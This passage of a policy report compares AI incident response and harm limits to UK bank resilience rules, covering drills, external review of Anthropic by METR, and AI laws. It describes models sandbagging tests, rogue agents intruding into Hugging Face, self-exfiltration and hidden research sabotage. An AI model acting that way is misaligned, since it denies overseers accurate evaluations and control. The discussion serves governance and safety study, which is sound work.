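Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the example of a fairly weak model that can tell, if prompted, that it is being evaluated, and that subtly underperforms when instructed to. This is a serious problem for capability evaluations, but it matters less in a drill where people or simple programs play the part of the model, because the developer is testing its own response and can choose how the simulated model behaves.

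A human tester may be slower than a real agent and worse at hiding from monitors, so a developer could pass the drill and fail in a real incident. The developer could make the drill harder by adding more agents or letting the tester see how the monitors work. Many monitors are themselves AI models, and the UK regulators warn that advanced systems can give different results when they repeat the same assessment. A developer that relies on such a monitor should run each drill several times before trusting a pass.

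People also behave differently when they expect a test. If staff know when the jailbreak will appear, the drill can't measure how long they would otherwise take to notice it. Only a small group should know the date, and some drills should happen at night or during a holiday. The group also needs a quick way to tell staff whether an alert is part of the drill, in case a real attack happens at the same time.

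Live drills can be dangerous. The Hugging Face attack began as a test with some safeguards turned off. A developer should use decoys and dummy data wherever it can, and keep real models out of the agent drill until it has shown that it can stop a scripted agent. UK banks face a similar restriction in their live tests. For the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, desk exercises and harmless stand-ins may be the only responsible options.

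Publishing the results in full could help attackers. The Bank of England publishes general findings from its tests but keeps individual firms' results confidential. A developer might reasonably withhold the details of a weakness it has not yet fixed, but it could still publish how long each stage took and whether it passed.

Developers have few past incidents to base scenarios on, and some of the worst scenarios have never happened. Banks face a milder version of this problem, since major cyber attacks are rare and victims often keep the details private. In its letter on its 2024 test, the Bank suggests ways to make an invented scenario more severe: the disruption could last longer, begin at a worse time of day, affect more systems or disable the first backup. A developer could take the Hugging Face incident and ask what would have happened if there had been twice as many agents, or if the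 victim had not cut them off.

This makes the scenarios more varied, but it can't show how likely they are. A pass is evidence that the developer could cope with that failure, at that speed, with the staff and systems it had on the day. The result may soon be out of date, because the ECB's exercise ran from January to July and an AI developer may release several models in that time. Short drills after each major change to a model, its monitors or its number of users would probably be more useful than one large exercise a year.

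A new testing programme will probably produce many failures at first. Regulators kept the Bank's early stress tests exploratory partly so that they and the firms could learn from them, and AI developers may also be more candid if they are not penalised for a poor first result. Developers should still set a pass mark before each drill, because otherwise a company that took 18 hours to stop a jailbreak could decide afterwards that this was fast enough.

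## Who would set the limits, check them and enforce them?

A developer that chooses the pass mark for its own drills can also lower it. UK banks have less freedom to do this, because supervisors can read their self-assessments, question their assumptions and fine them. AI developers have copied parts of this arrangement, but they rely mostly on their own staff or on outsiders they invite.

| Part of the UK system | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difference |
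|---|---|---|
| The board approves the tolerances and the self-assessment | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report | The board usually receives the report after the decision |
| A senior manager answers personally for resilience | The Responsible Scaling Officer | No regulator approves the appointment |
| Supervisors can demand the self-assessment | Anthropic's Risk Reports and outside reviewers, and OpenAI's governance framework | The company decides most of what outsiders see |
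| Regulators can order repairs and impose fines | New laws in California, New York and the EU | The American laws mainly enforce disclosure and the developer's own promises |
| The Financial Policy Committee sets a tolerance for the whole payment system | None | Nobody adds up the harm from several developers' failures |
| Regulators oversee critical suppliers directly | The same regime covers some cloud companies that sell AI models | It covers only their services to UK finance |

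### Who answers for a failure inside the company?

The PRA expects the executive in charge of a bank's operations to take responsibility for its resilience work. Regulators must approve that person before they take up the post. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. TSB's former chief information officer was fined separately from the bank. The risk of a personal penalty gives managers a reason to tell the board about problems.

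Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has some similar duties. Under Anthropic's policy, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, makes sure the safety work has enough resources and deals with reports that the company has broken its own rules. But the officer also proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it, whereas a bank's head of operations can't rewrite the PRA's rules. Employees can take a complaint to another executive, or to a board member if it concerns the officer. This protects employees who report a problem but doesn't give anyone outside Anthropic the power to act on it.

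Anthropic's board also has a smaller role than a bank's, which must approve every self-assessment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must explicitly approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. The extra check is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure may find such arguments too convincing.

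### How much can outside reviewers check?

UK supervisors can require a bank to pay for an independent expert's report on its weaknesses. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review in a narrower set of cases, when the Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them.

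Anthropic has invited more scrutiny than this rule requires. METR (2026) found in May that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covered the danger that misaligned AI systems might sabotage important work. Its argument rests on eight claims, the first being that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The company rated the risk of catastrophe as low, up from very low in February.

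METR's reviewers broadly agreed with the rating, but not with all the reasons for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave more credit to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers also saw evidence Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

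A safety argument that depends on a model's weaknesses will become less convincing as models improve. A bank supervisor who reached a similar conclusion could order the bank to strengthen its controls by a set date. METR could only publish its opinion, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. But their review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

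METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September also depended largely on Anthropic. According to METR (2026), the evidence included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days to run a small number of tests itself, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed it off.

Access has improved since then. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, as it did in METR's November assessment of automated research.

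Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to refuse the audit.

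METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR's assessments depend on developers agreeing to them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but all four companies chose to take part, and a developer with something to hide could decline.

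One disclosure in the August report shows the value and limits of self-assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the gap lasted eleven months even though the company had made those classifiers central to its safety policy. A supervisor might not have found the gap any sooner, but could have ordered Anthropic to check its other safeguards for similar gaps.

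### Who is responsible for the whole system?

Even if each bank sets a reasonable tolerance for itself, several banks failing together could cause an intolerable disruption. The Financial Policy Committee therefore sets a tolerance for the payment system as a whole, under which payments should be complete by the end of the day they are due. The Bank of England's stress tests showed that the committee sometimes has to allow exceptions and that banks don't always understand what the limit requires of them.

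AI has no equivalent. Suppose the same jailbreak works on ten developers' models, and each developer can keep the harm to 500 people. The total could still reach 5,000. If a public authority decided that society could tolerate no more than 2,000, it might limit each developer to 200, or set stricter limits for the most widely used models. A developer couldn't work out its fair share alone, because it wouldn't know how quickly the others could respond.

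The financial authorities can also supervise suppliers that many firms share. In July 2026 the Treasury designated the first four critical third parties, which are subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that provide cloud services. It added five more companies on 17 November, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. The EU had designated 19 suppliers under DORA when Katten published *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

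Regulators can gather information from these suppliers, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for financial firms. They must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service the regime covers, which is already close to an impact tolerance for a technology company.

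HM Treasury could add an AI developer to the list. It expects to designate only a small number of suppliers, but can do so without a recommendation from the regulators (HM Treasury, 2024). If enough banks came to rely on one company's models, its failure might threaten the financial system in the same way as a cloud outage. Some banks already obtain AI models through the designated cloud providers, so the regulators may be able to examine part of that service now.

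Designation would still leave most potential victims of AI unprotected. Oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The regulators could ask OpenAI how quickly it would restore a model that banks used, but not whether its research agents might break into Hugging Face. The regime is more useful as a precedent, because it shows that a government can supervise a foreign technology company's most important services without licensing the whole company.

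### What do the AI laws require?

California, New York and the EU have each made some safety duties compulsory for the largest developers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm covered | A single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes damage above $1 billion | Broadly the same as in California | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
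| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

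California's figure of 50 people, like the numbers in Anthropic's first policy, defines the catastrophes that a developer must assess and try to prevent, but doesn't set a harm limit.

The reporting duties also do not cover many failures. Under California's law, an agent's escape from its developer's control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though deception by a model can count without either. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it internally, which is longer than any deadline in the table. California would probably not have required a report, however, because the breach hurt nobody physically. Even when a developer must report, the American laws send the information to state officials, who may not be able to warn the victim.

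The American penalties are small relative to the developers' revenue. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of revenue. By comparison, TSB, a medium-sized bank, paid £48.65 million. The EU's powers are closer to those of a bank supervisor. The European Commission can impose larger fines, and it can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. New York has placed its AI oversight office in the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers.

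Laws that enforce a company's own promises can give it a reason to promise less. OpenAI has two public documents on severe risks. It describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticises it for containing no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility.

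Two documents may be clearer than one, because a policy for rapidly changing risks doesn't work well as a compliance manual. But if the stricter commitments appear only in the voluntary document, a legal duty to follow the framework may not cover the most important promises.

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals to regulate frontier AI, though none had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that states could keep stricter laws. They differ in how much further they would go:

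- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the regulator block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties.

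The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, because its evaluators would work for the government and a developer couldn't dismiss them. Liability to third parties would also give developers a financial reason to protect people who aren't their customers. However, most of the Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, is meant mainly to prevent harm. A regulator would also need to test what the developer could do if something went wrong after release.

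### When should other countries hear about an incident?

A national regulator may learn of a failure that could harm people in other countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The assessor first asks whether AI contributed to the incident and whether existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control.

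For other incidents, the assessor looks for earlier cases with the same cause and judges them together. The remaining criteria cover the type and severity of the harm, whether containing it requires help from other countries, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems share. The assessor then decides whether to escalate the incident internationally, send a less urgent alert or take no international action.

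Gomez and colleagues tried the method on ten incidents, and it led to five escalations, two alerts and three decisions to take no action. Under these criteria, the Hugging Face attack would probably have required immediate escalation for loss of control, whatever the damage. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise what the agents were doing.

The results also show why it matters how an authority counts failures. At the peak, users of Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. An assessor who considered each image separately might never have escalated the problem, but together the images were clearly severe. DORA already requires financial firms to combine related technology incidents that have the same cause. Gomez and colleagues found no such provision in SB 53. They also criticise the requirement for confirmed harm in both SB 53 and the EU AI Act, because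 a developer that discovers a theft of weights may never learn how the thief uses them. The EU code partly addresses this criticism by including serious cyber security breaches.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so there is no single incident to report. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues borrow from bank regulation and suggest setting a tolerance for the level of harm and escalating when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Developers would first have to agree on definitions and monitor the harm continuously.

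This proposal extends harm limits to problems that build up slowly, but the choice of baseline could hide a serious problem. If regulators treated 0.07% of users as normal, half a million people at risk would not trigger action. If the number of users doubled and the percentage stayed the same, a million people could be at risk without exceeding the tolerance. A regulator would need to limit the number of people as well as the rate, and decide whether today's level is acceptable.

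The criteria also involve judgement. The severity scale had no good way to measure distress or loss of dignity, so the deepfakes did not reach the second-highest level in any single category. Ten incidents are too few to establish how often the method would miss a serious case or raise a false alarm. Still, the argument for compulsory reporting is strong, because developers usually see the first signs of danger but have the least reason to publicise them.

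### Would companies set their own limits too loosely?

An AI company pays for the controls that a strict limit requires, while other people suffer much of the harm from a loose limit. Banks have this problem too, and the FCA has found wide variation in impact tolerances and poor explanations for them. But a bank that fails its customers will at least face complaints, withdrawals and claims for compensation.

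An AI developer may escape much of this pressure, because the target of an attack or the person in an abusive image has no subscription to cancel. They may not know whom to blame either. Hugging Face didn't know when it announced the July attack.

Companies also have an interest in how the rules are designed. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. Calvin argued that the bill would also have made it extremely difficult for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the episode better, but said it had also made costly decisions in favor of safety, such as arguing for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed and building strong safeguards against biological weapons.

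Those decisions are evidence that a developer won't always choose the loosest limit it can get away with. They don't help people harmed by a less careful company, or by the same company after its leaders or finances change.

A public authority could best answer the objection by setting the limit and leaving the methods to the company. The PRA does part of this when it defines what an impact tolerance must protect but lets the bank choose the number of hours. An AI regulator should probably choose the number as well, at least for harm to outsiders. It might require every developer to be able to stop an agent within 24 hours of the agent first entering someone else's system, and to warn the system's owner within another day. One company could meet the limit with software that stops agents automatically, and another by keeping its agents on isolated networks. The regulator would watch the drills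 without having to approve each technical decision.

Anthropic has accepted much of the principle. Its policy recommends that third parties govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. This would also ease Anthropic's worry about competitors, since every company would have to meet the same standard.

The regulator would still need enough experts and information to know whether a limit was realistic. METR's researchers have struggled to agree on some of Anthropic's risks even with extensive access. Funding the regulator would be easier. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that UK authorities are consulting on how to recover the cost of supervising critical third parties, and governments could charge AI developers similarly.

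An official limit could also be too loose, and a developer might then use it to justify doing only the minimum. The regulator would need to revise the limit after incidents and drills, as the Financial Policy Committee did after its 2022 stress test. The regulator could reduce this risk further by keeping the developer liable for harm that stays within the limit.

Oversight across national borders is a harder problem. In the Medicare case, the developer, OpenAI, was American and the portal belonged to the Australian government. Australia could set a limit for harm to its citizens, but it would need American authorities' cooperation to inspect OpenAI's internal tests.

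## Which AI harms can be bounded after a failure, and which cannot?

A regulator could reasonably require a developer to stop a runaway agent within 24 hours, because the agent usually runs on computers the developer controls. The same deadline would do little about a stolen model, since the thief would still have it. Whoever sets a limit on harm therefore has to know whether any response could keep the harm within that limit.

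A limit on harm can be useful even if some of the harm is irreversible. When an agent copies private files, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy, but the developer can stop the agent before it reaches more files. The limit stops being useful when the harm that nobody can stop or undo might alone exceed it.

### What makes a response possible?

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence against threats to human survival. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. Their advice on response also applies to smaller disasters: detect the damage early, act quickly, and make sure the disaster can't disable the response. Combined with the way banks plan for outages, this suggests five conditions for relying on a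 harm limit:

- Someone notices the failure in time.
- Someone can still act on its cause.
- The harm grows slowly enough for them to finish.
- The people affected, or at least their society, can recover.
- Failures do not all come at once.

Some harms are hard to notice while they are small. A disease with a long incubation period, for example, can spread widely before anyone recognises the danger.

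A failure can take away the ability to respond to it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if its engineers needed the faulty model to write the repair, or if agents could edit the software used to stop them.

How fast a harm grows depends on how it spreads. A harm that doubles every six hours will be 16 times as large after a day, while one that doubles every hour will be almost 17 million times as large if there are enough potential victims. Some disasters, such as an asteroid strike, are enormous from the start, and others, such as a nuclear launch, become enormous in one step. An epidemic grows through many smaller steps, which gives people more chances to interrupt it.

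Recovery has to be judged separately for victims and for society. A town can recover from an accident that kills ten people, even though nothing can be done for those who died. A quick response to a deadly failure is still very valuable because it can prevent more deaths.

A response that works for one failure may not work when several happen at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns that unexpected combinations of failures may affect several protections at the same time. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all three fail together is one in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if a single shared flaw causes every failure.

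### How do five AI failures compare?

| Failure | Noticed in time? | Can someone act? | Slow enough? | Recovery possible? | Separate failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted model | Usually, with good monitoring | Yes, the developer | Often | For many harms | Not if one jailbreak works for everyone |
| Intrusion by an agent | Possible, but OpenAI was late | Yes, while the developer controls its computers | Only with a very fast response | Mostly | Not if agents share what they learn |
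| Stolen or released weights | A release, yes. A theft or later misuse, perhaps not | Nobody can recall every copy | Depends on what the model can do | Depends on the misuse | No, many people can misuse copies at once |
| Help with a biological weapon | Perhaps when someone asks for help | Police and health authorities | Perhaps before an attack, less so afterwards | Not for those who die | Several attacks could coincide |
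| Hidden sabotage of AI research | Not while it stays hidden | Yes, if someone finds it early | Unknown | Only if clean earlier versions exist | Not if one model does the research and the checking |

Misuse of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, is the closest of the five to a bank outage because the developer can close accounts and change the model for every user at once. The developer should expect to need those powers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

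A developer can't withdraw an answer that someone has already read. If a jailbreak produces fraudulent emails, the developer can block more of them and banks can refund some of the victims, but if it produces usable instructions for a biological weapon, one answer may be enough to enable an attack. Whether a harm can be bounded therefore depends more on the kind of harm than on where the model runs.

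The Hugging Face attack should have been possible to contain, since OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time and Hugging Face could replace its passwords. OpenAI's main failure was not noticing the attack. It has acknowledged that some early signs should have led to a faster response, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026).

An intrusion becomes much harder to contain if an agent copies its own weights to computers the developer can't reach. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be extremely costly, the authorities need a plan to contain the system and then remove it, because dormant copies might restart once the containment measures end. A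 response plan is no help when control can't be regained, so governments can only act in advance.

Containment can do serious damage too. For the worst cases, Gruetzemacher's plan includes shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic side effects to avoid something worse. A harm limit for such an incident would have to include people harmed by the response as well as those harmed by the AI.

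A developer can interrupt a theft of model weights while the thief is still copying the file, but it can't recall a complete copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that removing a published model from hosting websites will stop many casual users, but that determined ones can keep or share the copies they have. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Not every leak is catastrophic. In 2023, Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company had offered it to researchers on request, and no catastrophe followed. The harm from a leaked model depends on what people can do with it, including with techniques that don't exist yet. A developer can limit this in advance by removing dangerous material from the training data. The 2026 report says this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, although it may also make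 the model less useful.

A theft and a deliberate release both give outsiders the model's weights, but the developer has much more control over a release. The developer can first offer the model through its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models come with "no undo button" and calls for safety assurances before developers release powerful ones.

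If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, the developer has a much better chance of limiting the harm before the weapon is used than after. An attacker who has instructions still needs materials, equipment and time, so there may be weeks or months in which the developer can warn the police or a supplier can refuse an order. Once the attacker releases a pathogen that spreads between people, the developer can do almost nothing. Health authorities can trace contacts, impose quarantines and distribute vaccines, but their success depends on preparations the developer doesn't control.

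Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an engineered pandemic as a cascading risk, which means that an early response can be far more effective than a late one. If 100 people have the disease and the number of cases doubles every three days, there will be 3,200 cases after 15 days and more than 100,000 after 30. Good preparation might keep the outbreak from becoming a global disaster, but many people could still die, so a developer shouldn't treat an engineered pandemic as a harm it can bound.

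Hidden sabotage is the hardest harm to bound. A misaligned model working as a researcher might conceal a flaw in a safety test, or put one into the training data for the next model. The damage accumulates until someone notices, so the developer can't work out how much time it has to respond. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes underperform in tests without being detected, so the concern is not purely theoretical.

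If the developer does discover the sabotage, it can return to an earlier model and repeat the affected work, provided it knows how far back the problem goes. It could prepare by keeping old versions and having people or unrelated models reproduce its most important results. It could also ask staff to plant errors in its research and see how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers find 16 out of 20, they probably miss about a fifth of similar errors. But a capable saboteur might choose the kinds of errors they are most likely to miss, so they could miss a much larger share of the sabotage.

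### When can a developer ignore probability?

A bank sets its impact tolerance without considering how likely a disruption is. This is reasonable because the bank's customers, its regulator and usually the bank itself will survive to repair the damage, find the cause and shorten a tolerance that proved too long. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a loss that nobody survives.

One hypothetical activity fails often but never harms more than 500 people at a time. Another will probably never fail, but would permanently destroy civilisation if it did.

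| | Frequent, bounded failures | Rare, unbounded failure |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | 20 times a year | 1 chance in 1,000 each year |
| Worst single loss | 500 people harmed | Civilisation, permanently |
| Result after 100 years without improvement | Up to 1 million people harmed | 9.5% chance that the loss has happened |
| What people can learn from a failure | How to prevent the next one | Nothing they can use |

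If the first developer learned enough to halve its failures each year, it would have about 40 in total and harm at most 20,000 people. The second developer gets no such lessons. Even 50 years without a disaster would reveal little about its annual risk, because there is a 95% chance of a clean record if the risk is one in 1,000 and a 99.5% chance if it is one in 10,000. Yet over a century, the chance of losing civilisation is 9.5% at the higher risk and 1% at the lower.

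A harm limit of 500 people can't reflect that improvement, because the catastrophe exceeds the limit at either probability. The developer fails if it includes the catastrophe and passes if it excludes it as implausible, which UK rules allow for the most extreme circumstances. Neither result depends on how careful the developer has been. For a loss of this kind, the developer has to estimate the probability, despite the difficulties, or avoid the activity.

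A good recovery plan can also distract from how likely it is to be needed. Suppose one company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and society would have a 90% chance of recovering. The chance of permanent loss is 0.1%. Another company has a 10% chance of causing the same catastrophe, but a better recovery plan that works 95% of the time. Its chance of permanent loss is 0.5%, five times as high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* makes the general point that the chance of recovery should be part of a complete assessment, not a measure of success by itself.

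Cotton-Barratt and colleagues extend this calculation to all three layers of defence:

**Chance of extinction = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes global × chance that it then kills everyone**

If the three figures are 10%, 20% and 5%, their product is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves the product, so a planner should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. A large asteroid strike, for instance, would almost certainly become a global disaster, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or storing food than on trying to keep the damage local. Similarly, a developer shouldn't spend much on rehearsing its response to sabotage until it has some way to detect sabotage.

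But the cheapest improvements in each layer soon run out, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that anyone with a large enough budget should usually spend on all three layers.

### Why prepare for failure at all?

Prevention always leaves some risk, and a small failure rate can produce many failures. If a safeguard stops 99% of attacks, about ten of every 1,000 will get through. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' policies implicitly assume prevention will succeed, and that nobody has agreed what to do if it doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a model copies itself out of a company but fails to make itself more capable. It isn't clear who would take charge, or what other developers and cloud companies would do.

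Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to scenarios chosen by an independent panel. The plans would then be checked for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also put up money that they would lose if they broke their promises. Comparing the plans would address a weakness of separate harm limits, since two developers could each have a good plan that depends on the same cloud provider doing incompatible things.

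Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risks, and asks only whether some additional spending should go to resilience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly states that frontier AI should be expected to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place.

A company's safeguards on its own model also don't cover similar models that others build later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

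Governments could try to control every developer, but that might require very intrusive surveillance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Toner thinks AI is closer to that situation, since a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop a couple of years later.

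Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when almost anyone can get one. During that time, society knows what is coming and can prepare. Hospitals and power companies could improve their cyber security, while governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Delaying the release of open models would extend the buffer, so Toner supports some restrictions on access, though not as a permanent solution.

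Crossing a capability threshold could signal that this period has begun. OpenAI warned governments about Astra almost four weeks before its release, which gave defenders some time to prepare. Defenders may have much longer than four weeks, because the period lasts until comparable models are widely available. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, which is still a short time for a hospital to replace its software.

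Bernardi and colleagues divide society's preparations into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, an AI system might write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. Governments can discourage such attacks by prosecuting the senders (avoidance). Companies can train their staff and restrict access to sensitive files so that fewer emails succeed (defence). If an attacker still gets in, false documents on the company's servers can make the stolen information less valuable (remedy). None of these measures depends on which AI model the attacker used.

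AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives cars as a precedent for this kind of adaptation. Road deaths began to fall from around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. The comparison is encouraging, but those improvements took decades and followed a great many deaths.

### Could recovery plans make things worse?

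Preparing for failure appeals to developers partly because it lets them continue development. Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable because, unlike a pause, it doesn't require anyone to slow down. That is an advantage, but a company could also use its emergency plan to justify releasing a model that it shouldn't. Mengesha sees a similar danger in the proposed registry, where organisations might file detailed plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out, and these plans might create false confidence.

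Companies also misuse prevention in this way, by treating a filter as proof that a model is safe. But people are likely to discover a filter's flaws through ordinary use, while a plan for a catastrophe may look adequate until it is needed.

The burden is also badly distributed. If a developer's model helps someone start an epidemic, taxpayers pay for the vaccines, hospitals treat the patients, and people who never used AI may die. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* says that developers bear only some of the potential costs of their models, so they have limited reason to invest in society's defences. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million for projects to protect society, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but the money may not reach the people most at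 risk.

Governments could make developers bear some of the cost of AI harms through liability rules, compulsory insurance or a charge. These measures work for bounded harms but are much weaker against a catastrophe whose costs exceed the combined assets of the developer and its insurer, and they are useless if no one survives to make a claim.

The same report also found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work for AI, and some may help attackers as well as defenders.

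The most serious objection is that resilience normally improves through experience. Banks learned from TSB and CrowdStrike, and OpenAI changed its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Mengesha argues that more severe failures and shorter response times may make it undesirable or impossible to learn about AI this way. Drills can replace some of that experience, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* warns that lessons from local incidents don't easily extend to the collapse of a civilisation. A city recovering from a cyber attack can get help from its neighbours, but not if every city has suffered the same attack.

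Toner accepts a version of this objection. The time to adapt could be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. The argument also isn't meant to cover AI systems that try to take control, because people's long experience of adapting to dangerous tools doesn't include dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

### Combining thresholds with harm limits

The arguments on both sides are compatible if they apply to different harms. A developer could use capability thresholds to decide whether to build or release a model that might cause large-scale, irreversible harm. It could then use harm limits to decide how quickly it must be able to respond to other harms.

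| Failure | What must be in place beforehand | What applies if it happens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted model | Filters and monitoring suited to the model's abilities | A harm limit for each kind of recoverable harm |
| Intrusion by an agent | Isolated networks, and no access to the model's own weights | A limit on the time to stop the agents and warn victims |
| Stolen or released weights | A threshold that determines security and whether to publish | A limit on how much a thief can copy, then a rapid warning |
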